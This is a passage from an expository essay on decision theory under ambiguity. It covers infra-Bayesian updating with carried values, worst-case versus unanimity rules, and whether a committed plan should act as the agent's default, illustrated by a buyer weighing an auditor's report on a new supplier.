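A third approach, infra-Bayesianism, keeps every member of the set and adds information to each. Vanessa Kosoy developed it with Alex Appel as a modification of Bayesian decision theory for agents whose environment may not match any hypothesis they can consider (AXRP, 2021). *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* lists dynamic consistency among the requirements for updating and reports finding no good update rule for a plain set of environments.

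Kosoy and Appel's solution is to pair each member with a number. When a message arrives, the agent deletes the possibilities that the message rules out but does not rescale what remains of each member separately. A member that gave the message a low probability therefore carries little weight. The number records the value that the member expected from the branches that did not occur, given what the agent would have done there. If m is what remains of a member and b is its number, an act f is worth

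the minimum, over all pairs (m, b) in the set, of m(f) + b,

where m(f) is the sum of f's payoffs, each multiplied by the weight that m gives it. The agent chooses the act for which this minimum is highest.

Suppose the agent in the example hears "A", and would have acted if it had heard "not A".

| Accuracy of the source | Value carried from the "not A" branch | Total if it acts now | Total if it refrains now |
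|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.35 | −0.10 + 0.35 = 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 + 0.125 = 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.8 | −0.10 | 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25 | −0.10 |

The lowest total is 0.25 for acting and −0.10 for refraining, so the agent acts, as planned. Under the member that makes acting look bad after "A", acting had the highest expected gain after "not A", and the carried number offsets the bad result with that gain. Kosoy and Appel measure utility from 0 to 1 and then shift and rescale all the totals together, which doesn't change the ranking.

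The calculation depends on what the agent would have done after the other message. If it would have refrained, every carried number is 0, so acting after "A" is worth −0.10 in the worst case, and the agent refrains. Each choice is therefore best for an agent that would have made the same choice after the other message. To settle on acting, the agent has to compare whole plans, as it did before the message.

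Unlike Hanany and Klibanoff's agent, this one doesn't have to discard an accuracy merely because it conflicts with the plan. But it violates consequentialism in the same way, and its state of belief is no longer just a set of probabilities. Knowing how likely it considers A after the message isn't enough to predict what it will do, because its choice also depends on the carried numbers.

### When the plan is the default

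Hanany and Klibanoff, Epstein and Schneider, and Kosoy and Appel all use the worst-case rule. Under the unanimity rule, a plan can affect the agent more simply, by becoming its default. What follows is an inference from Bewley's rule, not a published result.

Before the message, the agent's default is never to act. It adopts the plan to act whichever message arrives because that plan has higher expected utility under every probability function in its set. After the message, the default could be either to stop or to carry on with the plan. If the default is to stop, the agent acts only if acting has higher expected utility under every function, whereas if the default is to carry on, it stops only if stopping does.

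| Default after the message | When the agent acts | Result at 0.2 to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | The lower probability of A is above 1/3 | Stops |
| Carrying on with the plan | The upper probability of A is at least 1/3 | Acts |

Widening the interval stops the plan in the first case and makes it harder to abandon in the second. The difference may be only whether the contract was signed before the audit. A buyer that has already signed with the new supplier will not cancel because of an audit of unknown accuracy, but if its board still has to approve the change after the audit, the same report can block approval. The present supplier therefore has a reason to push for a second vote, while the new supplier has a reason to push for an early signature.

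Bewley's theory doesn't determine whether the plan counts as the agent's default. One reason to think it does is that the agent has already left its old position for a plan with higher expected utility under every probability function in its set. But the agent may lose nothing by dropping a plan that exists only in its head, and if it can relabel its default at will, it can justify either keeping the plan or dropping it. The case for treating the plan as the default is stronger if the agent has signed a contract or delegated the decision.

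Making the plan the default can also keep the agent on a bad plan. If a later message widens the interval for A to 0.01–0.34, the agent carries on, although acting could lose about 0.49 on average and gain at most 0.01. The unanimity rule may also not settle which plan the agent initially adopts, since several plans can beat the original default without any of them beating the others.

### Real warnings and unforeseen messages

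An agent committed to a plan can still heed warnings, because the plan can include a response to them. When the buyer's source had an accuracy between 0.90 and 0.99, the better plan under every member of the buyer's set of probabilities was to switch after a good report and stay put after a bad one.

The objection is stronger when the source is an auditor with accuracy between 0.50 and 0.96, because the worst-case rule then selects the plan to switch regardless of the report. After a bad report, Hanany and Klibanoff's update preserves that plan by removing every member of the set that puts the probability of reliability below the buyer's threshold of 0.6, which means every accuracy above 6/7. These are the accuracies at which the buyer ought to heed the report. A buyer that treats the plan as its default keeps those accuracies in its set but still switches.

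A defender of planning can reply that the buyer took this risk into account when it chose the plan, and that it learned nothing new about the auditor's range of accuracy from the bad report. This is a good reply as long as the buyer learns nothing else. If it later learns that the auditor was right in fifty earlier cases, it faces a different decision, and the old plan shouldn't bind it. The reply also holds only if nobody chooses the auditor's accuracy after seeing the report. In the second of Grünwald and Halpern's two games, the opponent picks a probability function from the set after the observation, and the plan that was best in advance may no longer be best.

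Plans also can't cover every message. Hanany and Klibanoff's rules apply only to observations that every member of the set gave a positive probability, and Epstein and Schneider fix in advance what the agent can learn and when. Neither approach covers a message that the agent never imagined. If the agent decides afresh when it gets such a message, a sender can stop it from acting by finding one that is also ambiguous. If the agent follows its plan anyway, it will switch to the new supplier even after hearing that the supplier's only warehouse has burned down.

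A general instruction could cover some of these cases without a list of messages. The buyer might resolve to switch unless the upper probability that the supplier is reliable falls below 0.6. News of the fire would then stop the switch, but a message that only widened the interval would not. The same test applies when the plan is the default, so here too the buyer would switch despite the warning from the auditor whose accuracy is between 0.50 and 0.96. The instruction also works only if the buyer can form a credal set for the new situation. An unforeseen message may show that the original set left out something important, and then the fact that the plan was acceptable under every member of that set is a weak reason to keep to it.
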